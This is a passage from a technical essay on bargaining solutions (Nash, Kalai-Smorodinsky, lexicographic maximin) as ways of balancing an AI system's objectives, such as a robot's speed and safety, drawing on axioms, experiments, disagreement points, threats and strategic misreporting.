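Nash defended independence by arguing that if two people agree a deal is fair when choosing from a large set, they should also be willing to promise not to consider some of the other deals in that set. They lose nothing by keeping the promise, and it puts them in the same position as people who had only the smaller set to begin with.

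Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, describe a case in which independence is less convincing. Two diners must order the same dish to get a discount. The first prefers steak to roast beef, the second prefers roast beef to steak, and they settle on steak. The waiter then mentions that there is also shrimp, which the first diner likes least and the second likes best. Roast beef is now the middle option for both, so they may well switch to it, although neither orders the shrimp.

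Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, trace criticism of the axiom to 1957. They also cite the view that economists adopted the Nash solution mainly because it is easy to calculate.

### Adding policies

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Suppose new policies become available that leave the best possible speed score unchanged and allow at least as much safety as before at every level of speed. The safety score of the chosen compromise must then be at least as high as before. The same holds with speed and safety swapped.

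The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the robot's engineers discover a policy that scores (0.9, 0.55), and the robot may choose at random between policies. The new policy lies well outside the old frontier, and the ideal point is still (1, 1). The Nash solution selects the new policy because it has the largest available product, 0.495. Safety's score falls from 0.577 to 0.55, even though the discovery raised the highest achievable safety score at most speeds and didn't lower it at any speed.

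Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, both scores rise from 0.618 to 0.667. The new frontier includes a straight edge from the all-safety policy at (0, 1) to the new policy, and the point with equal scores lies on that edge. To reach it, the robot uses the new policy in about 74% of its runs and the all-safety policy, which has a speed of 0, in the rest. An owner who judges each run separately may not consider this an improvement. If the robot cannot randomize, the point with equal scores stays at 0.618.

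Kapeller and Steinerberger illustrate the same effect with two feasible sets. Going from the smaller set to the larger moves the Nash solution from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) but leaves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution at (0.7, 0.7).

In machine learning, replacing a model with a more flexible one enlarges the feasible set. Han and colleagues point out that such an upgrade can harm a group under the Nash solution. In the robot example, speed gains 0.233 and safety loses 0.027, which many owners would accept. A group of patients whose diagnoses became less accurate after an upgrade would have more reason to object.

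Under the shared axioms, no solution can satisfy both independence and individual monotonicity, since only Nash's satisfies independence. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes the independence axiom and, without assuming a convex feasible set, derives solutions that maximize a weighted product of rescaled scores. The optimization itself determines the weights, and the resulting family of solutions connects Nash with Kalai-Smorodinsky.

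The practical difference between the two solutions is limited. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures the straight-line distance between them in two-sided problems with a convex feasible set, a disagreement point of (0, 0) and an ideal point of (1, 1). The largest possible distance is 0.372, which occurs when the frontier runs flat from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) and then drops in a straight line to (1, 0). In that case, Nash selects (0.5, 1), which gives one side its maximum payoff, and Kalai-Smorodinsky selects (2/3, 2/3). In the robot example, the distance is 0.063.

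An equally weighted sum can end up much further away, even after rescaling. Suppose the frontier runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.01) and then drops to (1, 0). The sum is largest at (1, 0.01), where one side gets almost nothing, while both bargaining solutions stay close to (0.5, 0.5). The distance from the sum's choice to either bargaining solution approaches 0.707 as the 0.01 shrinks towards zero.

### The weights behind a bargain

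Nash's proof that his axioms allow only one solution also shows how to turn that solution into a weighted sum. It begins by changing the units so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). For the robot, this means multiplying speed by 1.5 and safety by 1.732.

The next step shows that no feasible point has rescaled scores that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were such a point, (1 + *p*, 1 + *q*), with *p* + *q* greater than 0. Because the feasible set is convex, the points on the line from (1, 1) to this point are feasible too. A small fraction ε of the way along the line, the product is

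(1 + ε*p*)(1 + ε*q*) = 1 + ε(*p* + *q*) + ε²*pq*.

When ε is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product is greater than 1. But the largest product is 1, so no such point can exist.

Nash then applies the axioms to a square that contains the whole feasible set, is symmetric between the two bargainers, and has one edge on the line where the scores add up to 2. If every point in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). That point is still available after the infeasible points are removed, so by independence it remains the solution. Invariance to rescaling means this solution can be converted back to the original units.

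The middle step is enough to find the weights, because it shows that the Nash solution maximizes the sum of the rescaled scores, which is 1.5*a* + 1.732*b* in the original units. Dividing both coefficients by their total gives weights of 0.464 for speed and 0.536 for safety. In general, each side's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain. Nydegger and Owen add that the Nash solution is the only outcome that, under a single pair of weights, both maximizes the weighted total and makes the two weighted gains equal.

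An example from Nash's paper shows the weights at work. Bill and Jack can swap belongings, which they value as follows:

| Item | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

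In the Nash solution, Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5. Bill's and Jack's weights are therefore in the ratio 1/12 to 1/5, so a unit of value to Jack counts 2.4 times as much as a unit to Bill. A single agent can apply these weights item by item. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 × 2.4 = 2.4 to Jack, so it goes to Jack. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 × 2.4 = 4.8 to Jack, so it goes to Bill. Assigning every item this way reproduces the Nash trade, and any ratio between 2 and 3 would give the same result.

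With equal weights, Bill would keep the ball, and the whip, bat and hat could go to either of them. If Bill got all three, Jack would receive only the book, worth 4 to him, in return for things worth 6, so he would be better off refusing to trade.

The weights for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution follow from the slope of the frontier, though there is no equally simple formula for them. For the robot, *w*₂/*w*₁ = 2*b*, so at *b* = 0.618 the weights are 0.447 for speed and 0.553 for safety.

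One agent can therefore reproduce either bargain on a known convex frontier. Bargaining provides a way to choose the weights but adds no new outcomes.

These weights, however, are specific to one frontier. After the ban on high speeds, an agent needs weights of 0.413 and 0.587 to match Kalai-Smorodinsky. After the engineers discover the new policy, the matching weights are one third and two thirds, but every point on the straight edge then gives the same combined reward, so the agent might use the all-safety policy every time. To avoid this, it can maximize the smaller of the two fractions directly, just as it can maximize the Nash product directly. With either method, the designer also doesn't need to know the bargain beforehand to calculate weights.

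The argument requires convexity, which is missing if the robot has only a fast, a safe and a balanced program and cannot randomize among them. Rescaling the balanced program from (0.4, 0.4) to (1, 1) moves the fast program from (1, 0) to (2.5, 0), whose scores add up to more than 2. No feasible points lie between these two programs, so Nash's middle step fails and no weights select the balanced program.

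Han and colleagues identify models for which filling in such dents adds no new efficient points. In these models, the loss, which measures prediction error in training, is a convex function of the parameters, and the set of allowed parameters is closed, bounded and convex. Linear regression meets these conditions, but the loss of a deep neural network is generally not convex in its parameters.

### Three or more objectives

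The Nash solution extends easily to any number of objectives, because the agent can maximize the product of all the gains and the same axioms still single out this solution. With more than two objectives, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can miss an improvement for one side that takes nothing from the others, because it insists on equal fractions. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give an example with three sides in which the largest equal fractions are (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is also feasible.

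The waste can be large. Suppose speed and safety draw on one budget and always add up to 1, while eight other objectives conflict with nothing and could each reach 1. Requiring equal fractions would hold all ten objectives at 0.5, for a total of 5 instead of 9. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) also warns that the solution can force a very small total gain when much larger gains are possible.

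Roth (1979) proved in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* that no efficient solution for three or more sides can keep all the other properties that Kalai-Smorodinsky has for two. Suppose, for example, that a robot is also scored on how quietly it runs. Its speed and safety scores add up to at most 1, and it can be perfectly quiet without lowering either score. Efficiency then requires a score of 1 for quietness. An upgrade then allows any combination in which no score exceeds 1 and the three add up to at most 2. All the old policies remain available, and the best possible score for each objective is still 1. The three objectives are now interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require a score of two thirds for each. Quietness has fallen from 1 to two thirds, which violates individual monotonicity.

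The usual fix is the lexicographic maximin solution. It maximizes the smallest fraction, then maximizes the second-smallest among the points that remain, and so on. In Goel and Krishnaswamy's example this selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), and with two sides it gives the same answer as Kalai-Smorodinsky. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proved that it is the only solution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance to rescaling and restricted versions of both disputed axioms. In the restricted versions, independence applies only when the ideal point stays the same, and monotonicity for one side applies only when the combinations available to all the others stay the same, which excludes the upgrade to the quiet robot. Han and colleagues adopt this solution for three or more groups but leave open how to compute it efficiently, which becomes harder as the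 number of groups grows.

### Which solution people choose

Nydegger and Owen tested the disputed axiom on male students who bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Another ten pairs did the same task, except that one student in each pair could receive at most 60 cents. Like the ban on high speeds, this limit leaves the Nash solution unchanged, at 50 cents each, but it moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 37.5 cents for the limited student and 62.5 cents for the other. All ten of these pairs also split the dollar equally.

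The remaining ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to one student and one cent to the other. Invariance to rescaling implies that each student should get 30 chips, just as if the chips were worth the same to both. Every pair gave 20 chips to the student who earned two cents per chip and 40 to the other, so that each received 40 cents. The students' behavior was consistent with independence but contradicted invariance to rescaling, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both assume.

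*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports much the same result from a larger experiment, with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. In one version, one person's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's, and each person would keep 30 hens if they failed to agree. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky both predict 75 hens each, but equal earnings would require splitting them 50 and 100. Across twelve versions, equal earnings were the most common agreement, and both solutions predicted the results poorly.

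The data supported independence as well as monotonicity. An equal division of money can satisfy both because it is not invariant to rescaling.

*Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, 2021) reports an experiment in which buyers and sellers agreed on a quantity and a payment. When buyers had little money, a rule that gives both sides equal gains fitted the deals much better than the Nash solution did. Steinerberger cites this experiment as support for Kalai-Smorodinsky, but Duffy and colleagues did not test that solution, because in their setting it responds to a shortage of money in much the same way as Nash. They do mention a 1978 experiment by Heckathorn in which the results came closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky, and a 2019 study by Galeotti and colleagues that contradicted both solutions. In the 2019 study, when equality reduced the total payoff, a substantial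 share of participants chose an unequal division with a higher total, as an equally weighted sum would.

These participants were dividing money, so they could compare their gains in a common unit. Speed and safety have no common unit, so the result of equalizing their raw scores depends on the scales used. The robot would spend 38% of its budget on safety if safety were measured from 0 to 1, but about 1% if it were measured from 0 to 10.

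## How the disagreement point moves the outcome

Both bargaining solutions count gains from the disagreement point, so moving that point changes the compromise even when the available policies stay the same. Up to now the robot with a fixed budget has had a disagreement point of (0, 0). Suppose it instead falls back on a factory setting that scores *d* on speed and 0 on safety. The Nash solution then maximizes (*a* − *d*)*b*. On the frontier *a* = 1 − *b*², so the product equals (1 − *d*)*b* − *b*³. It is largest where its slope, 1 − *d* − 3*b*², is zero, which gives *b*² = (1 − *d*)/3 and

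*a* = (2 + *d*)/3.

For Kalai-Smorodinsky, the best possible speed score is still 1, but safety can now reach only √(1 − *d*), because speed must keep at least *d*. Let *t* be the fraction of its largest possible gain that each side receives. Then *b* = *t*√(1 − *d*), and speed gains *t*(1 − *d*). On the frontier, speed's gain also equals 1 − *d* − *b*², or (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*²). Setting the two expressions equal gives 1 − *t*² = *t*, so *t* is 0.618 whatever the value of *d*, and

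*a* = *d* + 0.618(1 − *d*) = 0.618 + 0.382*d*.

An extra tenth of a point in speed's fallback therefore adds 0.033 to its final score under Nash and 0.038 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The same method works when safety has the better fallback, though the formulas are less tidy. Each pair in the table gives speed first and safety second:

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal weights |
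|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.618, 0.618) | (0.750, 0.500) |
| (0.3, 0) | (0.767, 0.483) | (0.733, 0.517) | (0.750, 0.500) |
| (0, 0.3) | (0.529, 0.686) | (0.515, 0.696) | (0.750, 0.500) |

Either bargaining solution can be more sensitive to the disagreement point, depending on which objective's fallback improves. When speed's fallback improves by 0.3, Kalai-Smorodinsky raises speed by 0.115, while Nash raises it by 0.100. When safety's fallback improves by 0.3, Nash raises safety by 0.109, while Kalai-Smorodinsky raises it by 0.078.

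The fallback does not affect the weighted sum, so nobody can use it to manipulate the outcome. But even if the factory setting scored 0.8 on speed, an agent with equal weights would still choose a setting that scores 0.75.

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, showed that these changes generally go in the same direction. If one side's disagreement score rises while the feasible set and the other disagreement scores stay the same, the best-known solutions raise that side's payoff. Bossert lists Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution, which gives all sides equal gains, among those Thomson examined. Thomson also found that the solutions do not generally meet a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain from the change.

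With three objectives, raising the fallback for one can also raise the score of another. Suppose a delivery robot puts a share *x* of its power into the motor and scores *x* on speed, *x* on deliveries and 1 − *x* on quietness. If all three fallbacks are 0, the Nash solution maximizes *x*²(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.667. If the fallback for speed rises to 0.3, *x* rises to 0.730. The deliveries score rises as much as the speed score, although the fallback for deliveries is still 0.

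A better fallback can hurt a player when agreement does not have to be unanimous. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) analyzed a model in which negotiations may end after a failed round. Under unanimity, a player's payoff always rises with its disagreement value. Under majority rules it can fall, because the others can form a majority without a player who would demand a larger share.

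### Choosing a disagreement point for objectives

If two people haggling over a house fail to agree, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. A speed agent and a safety agent inside one robot cannot walk away, so if they fail to agree, the robot does whatever its designer programmed for that case. A single agent that calculates the Nash solution does not bargain, but the formula still requires a disagreement point.

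Philosophers have met the same problem in work on moral uncertainty, which asks how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as bargainers. They raise each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of the probability the person assigns to that theory, then multiply the results. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for a disagreement point that makes the method give sensible answers. They consider the worst outcome for each theory, letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and an option set from outside, such as doing nothing.

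An AI designer could use any of these, or the policy already in use. For the robot they lead to very different compromises:

| What happens without a deal | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing | (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| Each side gets its worst score on the frontier | (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| The robot keeps a current policy that favors speed | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.952, 0.219) | (0.951, 0.222) |
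| A coin flip decides which agent rules | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.631, 0.608) | (0.630, 0.608) |
| Each agent controls half the budget | (0.5, 0.707) | (0.500, 0.707) | (0.500, 0.707) |

Using inaction as the disagreement point favors any objective that inaction satisfies. In this example, a robot that is switched off scores 0 on safety, which treats safety as a service the robot provides. If the score measured freedom from accidents instead, switching the robot off would be perfectly safe and the disagreement point would be (0, 1). The safety agent could then reject every policy that lets the robot move. Similarly, using a language model that refuses every request as the disagreement point would favor harmlessness over helpfulness, because refusing does no harm but gives no help.

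Using the current policy as the disagreement point guarantees that neither objective scores worse than it does today, which makes a change easier to defend to users. It also preserves whatever bias the current policy has. The robot that starts at (0.9, 0.1) improves on both scores but still puts less than 5% of its budget into safety. If the current policy is already on the frontier, bargaining changes nothing, even if that policy heavily favors one objective.

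If the fallback is to let a randomly chosen agent pick the policy, each objective has a chance of getting its favorite. The probabilities then act much like weights. Raising the speed agent's chance of being chosen from 50% to 70% moves the Nash solution from (0.631, 0.608) to (0.814, 0.432). This fallback also rewards extreme objectives, since an agent whose favorite policy is disastrous for the other agent makes the lottery worse for that other agent. If several policies tie for fastest, someone has to decide which one the speed agent would pick.

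The worst case depends on which policies count. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient animals. There are four applications:

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
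| Control of a disease in humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Random chemical tests on rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat tests, which do worse than the disease program on both theories. If only efficient proposals count toward the disagreement point, it is (10, 0). With equal credence in the two theories, the disease program then has the largest Nash product, 5 × 9 = 45. If the rat tests count as well, the disagreement point drops to (−50, 0), and cash has the largest product, 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease program. Counting the rat tests changes which of the other proposals gets funded, and the new choice is worse on the first theory, the one on which the rat tests lowered the worst case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to take the worst case only from the Pareto frontier. The robot would have the same problem if its designer counted crashes among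 the possible policies. A crash that scored −1 on safety would lower safety's score in the Nash solution from 0.577 to 0.333.

Another possibility is to divide the resources before the bargaining starts. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) divides a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to the person's credence in each, and the theories' representatives then bargain. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses a similar split of a philanthropist's donations, which many people find intuitive. For the robot, giving each agent half the budget leads to (0.5, 0.707). That point is on the frontier, so no deal can improve it for both agents, and the initial division determines the outcome.

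### How much one bargain covers

The fallback's effect also depends on whether the sides settle decisions one at a time or together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two others die. She must also spend a fixed budget on either helping local homeless people or reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two moral theories. The utilitarian theory slightly favors killing the one person, but gives much more weight to spending the money on extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favors helping the homeless, but gives much more weight to Jenny not killing.

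If the theories bargain over each decision separately and the worst case is the fallback, the Nash solution is to flip a fair coin for each decision. Each theory's expected score is then 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If they bargain over both decisions at once, each theory concedes the decision that matters less to it. Jenny then lets the two people die and gives the money to extinction risk, and each theory scores 9.

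For an AI system, this is a reason to bargain over a whole policy instead of each action, because step-by-step bargaining can miss trades between steps. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the example against bargaining, since no one can consider all of life's decisions together and any smaller bundle is arbitrary. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer, in their 2019 draft, to put the theories on a common scale and maximize a credence-weighted sum. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which method is better.

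### Threats

If agents can affect what happens without a deal, each gains by improving its own fallback or worsening the other's. Nash modeled this in 1953, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. The game has four steps:

1. Each side chooses a threat, which is a course of action that it must carry out if there is no deal.
2. The sides reveal their threats, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point.
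3. Each side independently demands a score.
4. If some feasible outcome meets both demands, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise both threats take effect.

Many pairs of demands are stable in the third step, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its demand alone. To choose among them, Nash assumed that the sides are slightly unsure which pairs of scores are feasible. As this uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach the Nash solution for the disagreement point from the second step. Each side can therefore predict how a threat will change the deal.

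Suppose the robot's fallback is (0.4, 0.4). Each agent can threaten to interfere with it, which would lower the other side's fallback by 0.3 and its own by 0.1. The Nash solution then gives these scores for speed and safety:

| | No threat from the safety agent | Threat from the safety agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat from the speed agent** | (0.640, 0.600) | (0.569, 0.657) |
| **Threat from the speed agent** | (0.732, 0.518) | (0.667, 0.577) |

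The speed agent and the safety agent each score higher by making the threat, whatever the other does. Both therefore threaten, which pushes the disagreement point down to (0, 0). The final compromise is still on the frontier because the agents reach a deal and never carry out the threats.

This depends on the first step's requirement that an agent must carry out its threat if talks fail. Interfering at that point would only lower the agent's own score further, so the other side has no reason to fear the threat unless the agent has committed itself to it. A program can commit more easily than a person if its code fixes what it will do and the other side can read the code.

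Preparing a threat can use up resources. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two agents who claim the same land. Each divides its labor between making guns and producing goods. If they fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and having more guns raises the chance of winning. Since extra land brings diminishing returns, both agents prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on the whole. They therefore divide the land by a rule known in advance, with the expected result of a fight as the disagreement point. Making more guns improves an agent's bargaining position but leaves less labor for producing goods.

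Anbarci and colleagues compared Kalai-Smorodinsky with two other rules. Split-the-surplus, also called the egalitarian solution, gives both sides the same gain over the disagreement point. The equal-sacrifice rule makes both sides fall equally far short of their best possible payoffs. Between identical agents, all three rules give each agent half the land, so all spending on guns is wasted. Anbarci and colleagues proved that the agents build the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Both agents are therefore best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus.

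The incentive to acquire guns depends on how directly each rule uses the disagreement point. Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly raises its owner's claim, while both agents share the loss in surplus. Under equal sacrifice, a gun hurts its owner by lowering the owner's best possible payoff, and helps only indirectly, by lowering the rival's best possible payoff too. The incentive under Kalai-Smorodinsky is a weighted average of the other two.

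Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of this ranking because it is hard to compare algebraically, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to agents who can also trade with each other. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, and when the gains from trade are large, both sides do better under the other rules.

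The ranking is less clear when the agents differ. In numerical tests, sometimes no rule was best for both agents when the differences between them were large. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was best for both in any of the tests.

An AI system would have the same problem if an agent could use computation to strengthen its own fallback rather than improve the joint policy. Equal sacrifice might reduce this waste, but it requires comparing the two sides' losses directly, and speed and safety have no common unit.

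### How strongly people respond

When two people divide a fixed sum of money and neither is averse to risk, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same split. Each person gets their own disagreement payoff plus half of what is left after subtracting both disagreement payoffs. Ann should therefore get 50 pence more if her disagreement payoff rises by £1, and 50 pence less if Bob's does. Adding the sizes of the two effects gives a responsiveness of 1.

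People respond less than this in experiments. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, assigned fallbacks at random, between 5% and 45% of the total, and changed them every round. Some pairs played a demand game, in which both people name an amount at the same time and get their fallbacks if the two amounts add up to more than the total. Others could exchange offers freely until time ran out. Responsiveness was about 0.4 in the demand game and 0.6 when pairs could exchange offers. Standard models of risk aversion cannot explain the shortfall, but a simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff can.

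People may ignore an advantage they got by luck, so Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks. Participants spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers before bargaining over £10, and each correct string added 15 pence to their fallback. One person in each pair got shorter strings, so the fallbacks usually differed. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person's fallback was worth more than £5, so that person would lose money by agreeing to an equal split.

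| | Demand game | Free offers for two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above £5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One fallback above £5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The table shows responsiveness, which theory predicts should be 1 in every cell, but only the bottom-right result is statistically compatible with that. An equal split seems to have attracted people as long as it cost neither of them money. Equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% with free offers when neither fallback was above £5, but only 5% and 8% when one was. Earning the fallback did not obviously raise responsiveness above the 2013 results, though the two experiments differ, so the comparison is rough.

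Given these results, both bargaining solutions would often give too much weight to the disagreement point if the aim is a compromise that people would accept as fair. This holds at least when the sides are dividing money and an equal split is available.

### Fixing the disagreement point

A designer can prevent threats by fixing the disagreement point in advance so that the agents cannot change it. If the designer uses an actual policy, such as the version of the system now in service, people can see what it does before they accept it as a minimum. The same policy can also still serve as the minimum if the units of a score change, whereas a weight would have to be adjusted to keep the same effect.

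Fixing the disagreement point is another way of setting the weights, because the weights that would produce the Nash solution depend on each side's gain over that point. If the robot's disagreement point is (0.25, 0), the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.5), which a weighted sum reaches with equal weights. If it is (0, 0.354), the Nash solution is (0.5, 0.707), which a weighted sum reaches by counting safety 1.41 times as much as speed.

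A designer who knows the frontier can therefore pick any compromise on it and find a disagreement point that produces that compromise. The simplest such point is the compromise itself.

The disagreement point can even override weights that the designer has set explicitly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the conditions for this in bargaining between moral theories. Suppose a person is 99% sure of a theory that gives option A a value of 1 and option B a value of 0, and 1% sure of a theory that reverses these values. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution chooses A with a probability of 99%. If the first theory's disagreement value is −50 instead, the probability falls to 49%. At −99 or lower, the Nash solution always chooses B, despite the 99% weight on the theory that prefers A.

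## Misreporting, delay and failed deals when agents negotiate for themselves

The calculations so far assume that whoever applies the bargaining rule knows every objective's true score. Agents that negotiate for themselves may have reasons to hide it. Suppose the robot's disagreement point is (0, 0), and the safety agent claims that a share *y* of the budget gives a safety score of *y*, when the true score is √*y*. The Nash solution then maximizes (1 − *y*)*y*, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets 1 − *y* equal to *y*. Both divide the budget equally. The true safety score is √0.5, or 0.707, compared with 0.577 under Nash and 0.618 under Kalai-Smorodinsky when the agent is honest. The speed score falls to 0.5, from 0.667 under Nash and 0.618 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

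The lie works under the Nash solution because the rule compares percentage changes in the two scores. At an equal division, moving 1% of the whole budget from safety to speed raises the speed score by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51, but lowers the true safety score by only 1%, from 0.707 to 0.700. If the safety agent reports honestly, the rule keeps moving budget from safety to speed until the two percentages match. Under the false report, safety also appears to lose 2%, so the division stays equal. Diminishing returns reduce an agent's share under this rule, so the agent gains by hiding them.

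### When lies only shift the division

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies two people who divide a single good under the Nash solution. Whatever the other person reports, each does best to report returns that diminish as little as the rules allow. If the rules forbid claiming increasing returns, both claim constant returns and split the good equally.

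For the robot, safety therefore gets half the budget whether its true score is √*y* or any other formula with diminishing returns. The designer may have chosen the Nash solution because it takes the shape of the frontier into account, but the agents' lies hide that shape. The lies still don't waste any of the budget. Both agents want as much of it as they can get, so every full division is efficient, and (0.5, 0.707) is on the true frontier.

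The ban on claims of increasing returns matters. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) removes it and adds a rule for incompatible claims: if the reported feasible set is not convex, a coin toss decides which agent gets everything. One of the paper's examples has the same scores as the robot, and under these rules any division that gives safety between 25% and 50% of the budget can be an equilibrium.

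At the lower end, the speed agent claims that three quarters of the budget is worth only half as much to it as the whole. The safety agent can accept the remaining quarter, for a true score of 0.5, or trigger a coin toss, which also gives it 0.5 on average. An agent that can commit to its report first therefore has an advantage. If the speed agent insists on three quarters and the safety agent insists on half, the coin toss gives each an average of 0.5. This is wasteful, because giving safety a quarter of the budget would leave its score at 0.5 and raise speed's to 0.75.

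### When lies destroy value

Lies can do more damage when the agents divide several resources and can misstate which ones they want. Suppose the robot has a battery and a processor, and the two agents value them as follows:

| | Battery | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed agent | 3 | 1 |
| Safety agent | 1 | 3 |

If both agents report their values honestly, the Nash solution gives the battery to the speed agent and the processor to the safety agent, and each scores 3. Suppose the speed agent instead claims to value the battery at 1.5 and the processor at 2.5. The rule compensates it for giving up most of the processor, so it gets the whole battery and a fifth of the processor's time. Its true score rises to 3.2, while the safety agent's falls to 2.4.

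The safety agent can gain in the same way by exaggerating its interest in the battery. But if both agents lie this way, the Nash solution gives the processor to the speed agent and the battery to the safety agent, and each scores only 1. This outcome is not stable, because either agent would get 2.4 by reporting truthfully again.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) examines games of this kind for a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. It finds that the stable outcomes include those of an imaginary market in which both agents have the same income and prices adjust until demand equals supply. In the example, the battery and the processor would have the same price, and each agent could afford one. The speed agent would buy the battery and the safety agent the processor, as if both had been honest.

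The reports behind this outcome are still false. Both agents claim to value the two resources equally, so many divisions tie under the bargaining rule. In Sobel's game, the agents also say how to break such ties, and they base this choice on their real preferences.

Other stable outcomes may be worse. Kıbrıs (2002) points out in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that manipulation can even lead to Pareto-inefficient outcomes. With two agents and private goods, a planner can prevent this by accepting only reports of constant returns, since every equilibrium in such reports is a market outcome of Sobel's kind. The guarantee is weaker for shared goods, such as a government project. Kıbrıs constructed an inefficient equilibrium for shared goods in which both agents reported constant returns, but it relied on an artificial rule that switches abruptly between favoring one agent and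 the other. Shared goods are often the closer comparison for an AI system, because a single policy has to serve all the objectives.

### Alternating offers

Agents can also bargain without submitting reports to a rule. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1 until one accepts the other's offer. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

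Suppose whoever makes an offer keeps a share *x*. A player who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and keeps *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The current proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* and has no reason to offer more. The two shares add up to 1, so *x* + δ*x* = 1 and

*x* = 1/(1 + δ).

The other player gets δ/(1 + δ) and accepts at once. With δ = 0.5, the proposer keeps two thirds of the pie. With δ = 0.99, the proposer keeps 50.3%, so going first hardly matters.

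The same reasoning works for the robot. Let (*a*₁, *b*₁) be the speed agent's proposal and (*a*₂, *b*₂) the safety agent's proposal. The speed agent offers just enough to prevent a refusal, so *b*₁ = δ*b*₂. The safety agent does the same, so *a*₂ = δ*a*₁. It follows that

*a*₁*b*₁ = *a*₁δ*b*₂ = *a*₂*b*₂.

The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product. As δ approaches 1, they converge along the frontier, from opposite sides, on the point with the largest product. On the frontier *a* = 1 − *b*², the two conditions give *b*₂² = 1/(1 + δ + δ²), which approaches one third.

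| Discount factor | Speed agent proposes first | Safety agent proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.857, 0.378) | (0.429, 0.756) |
| 0.9 | (0.701, 0.547) | (0.631, 0.607) |
| 0.99 | (0.670, 0.574) | (0.663, 0.580) |
| Approaching 1 | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.667, 0.577) |

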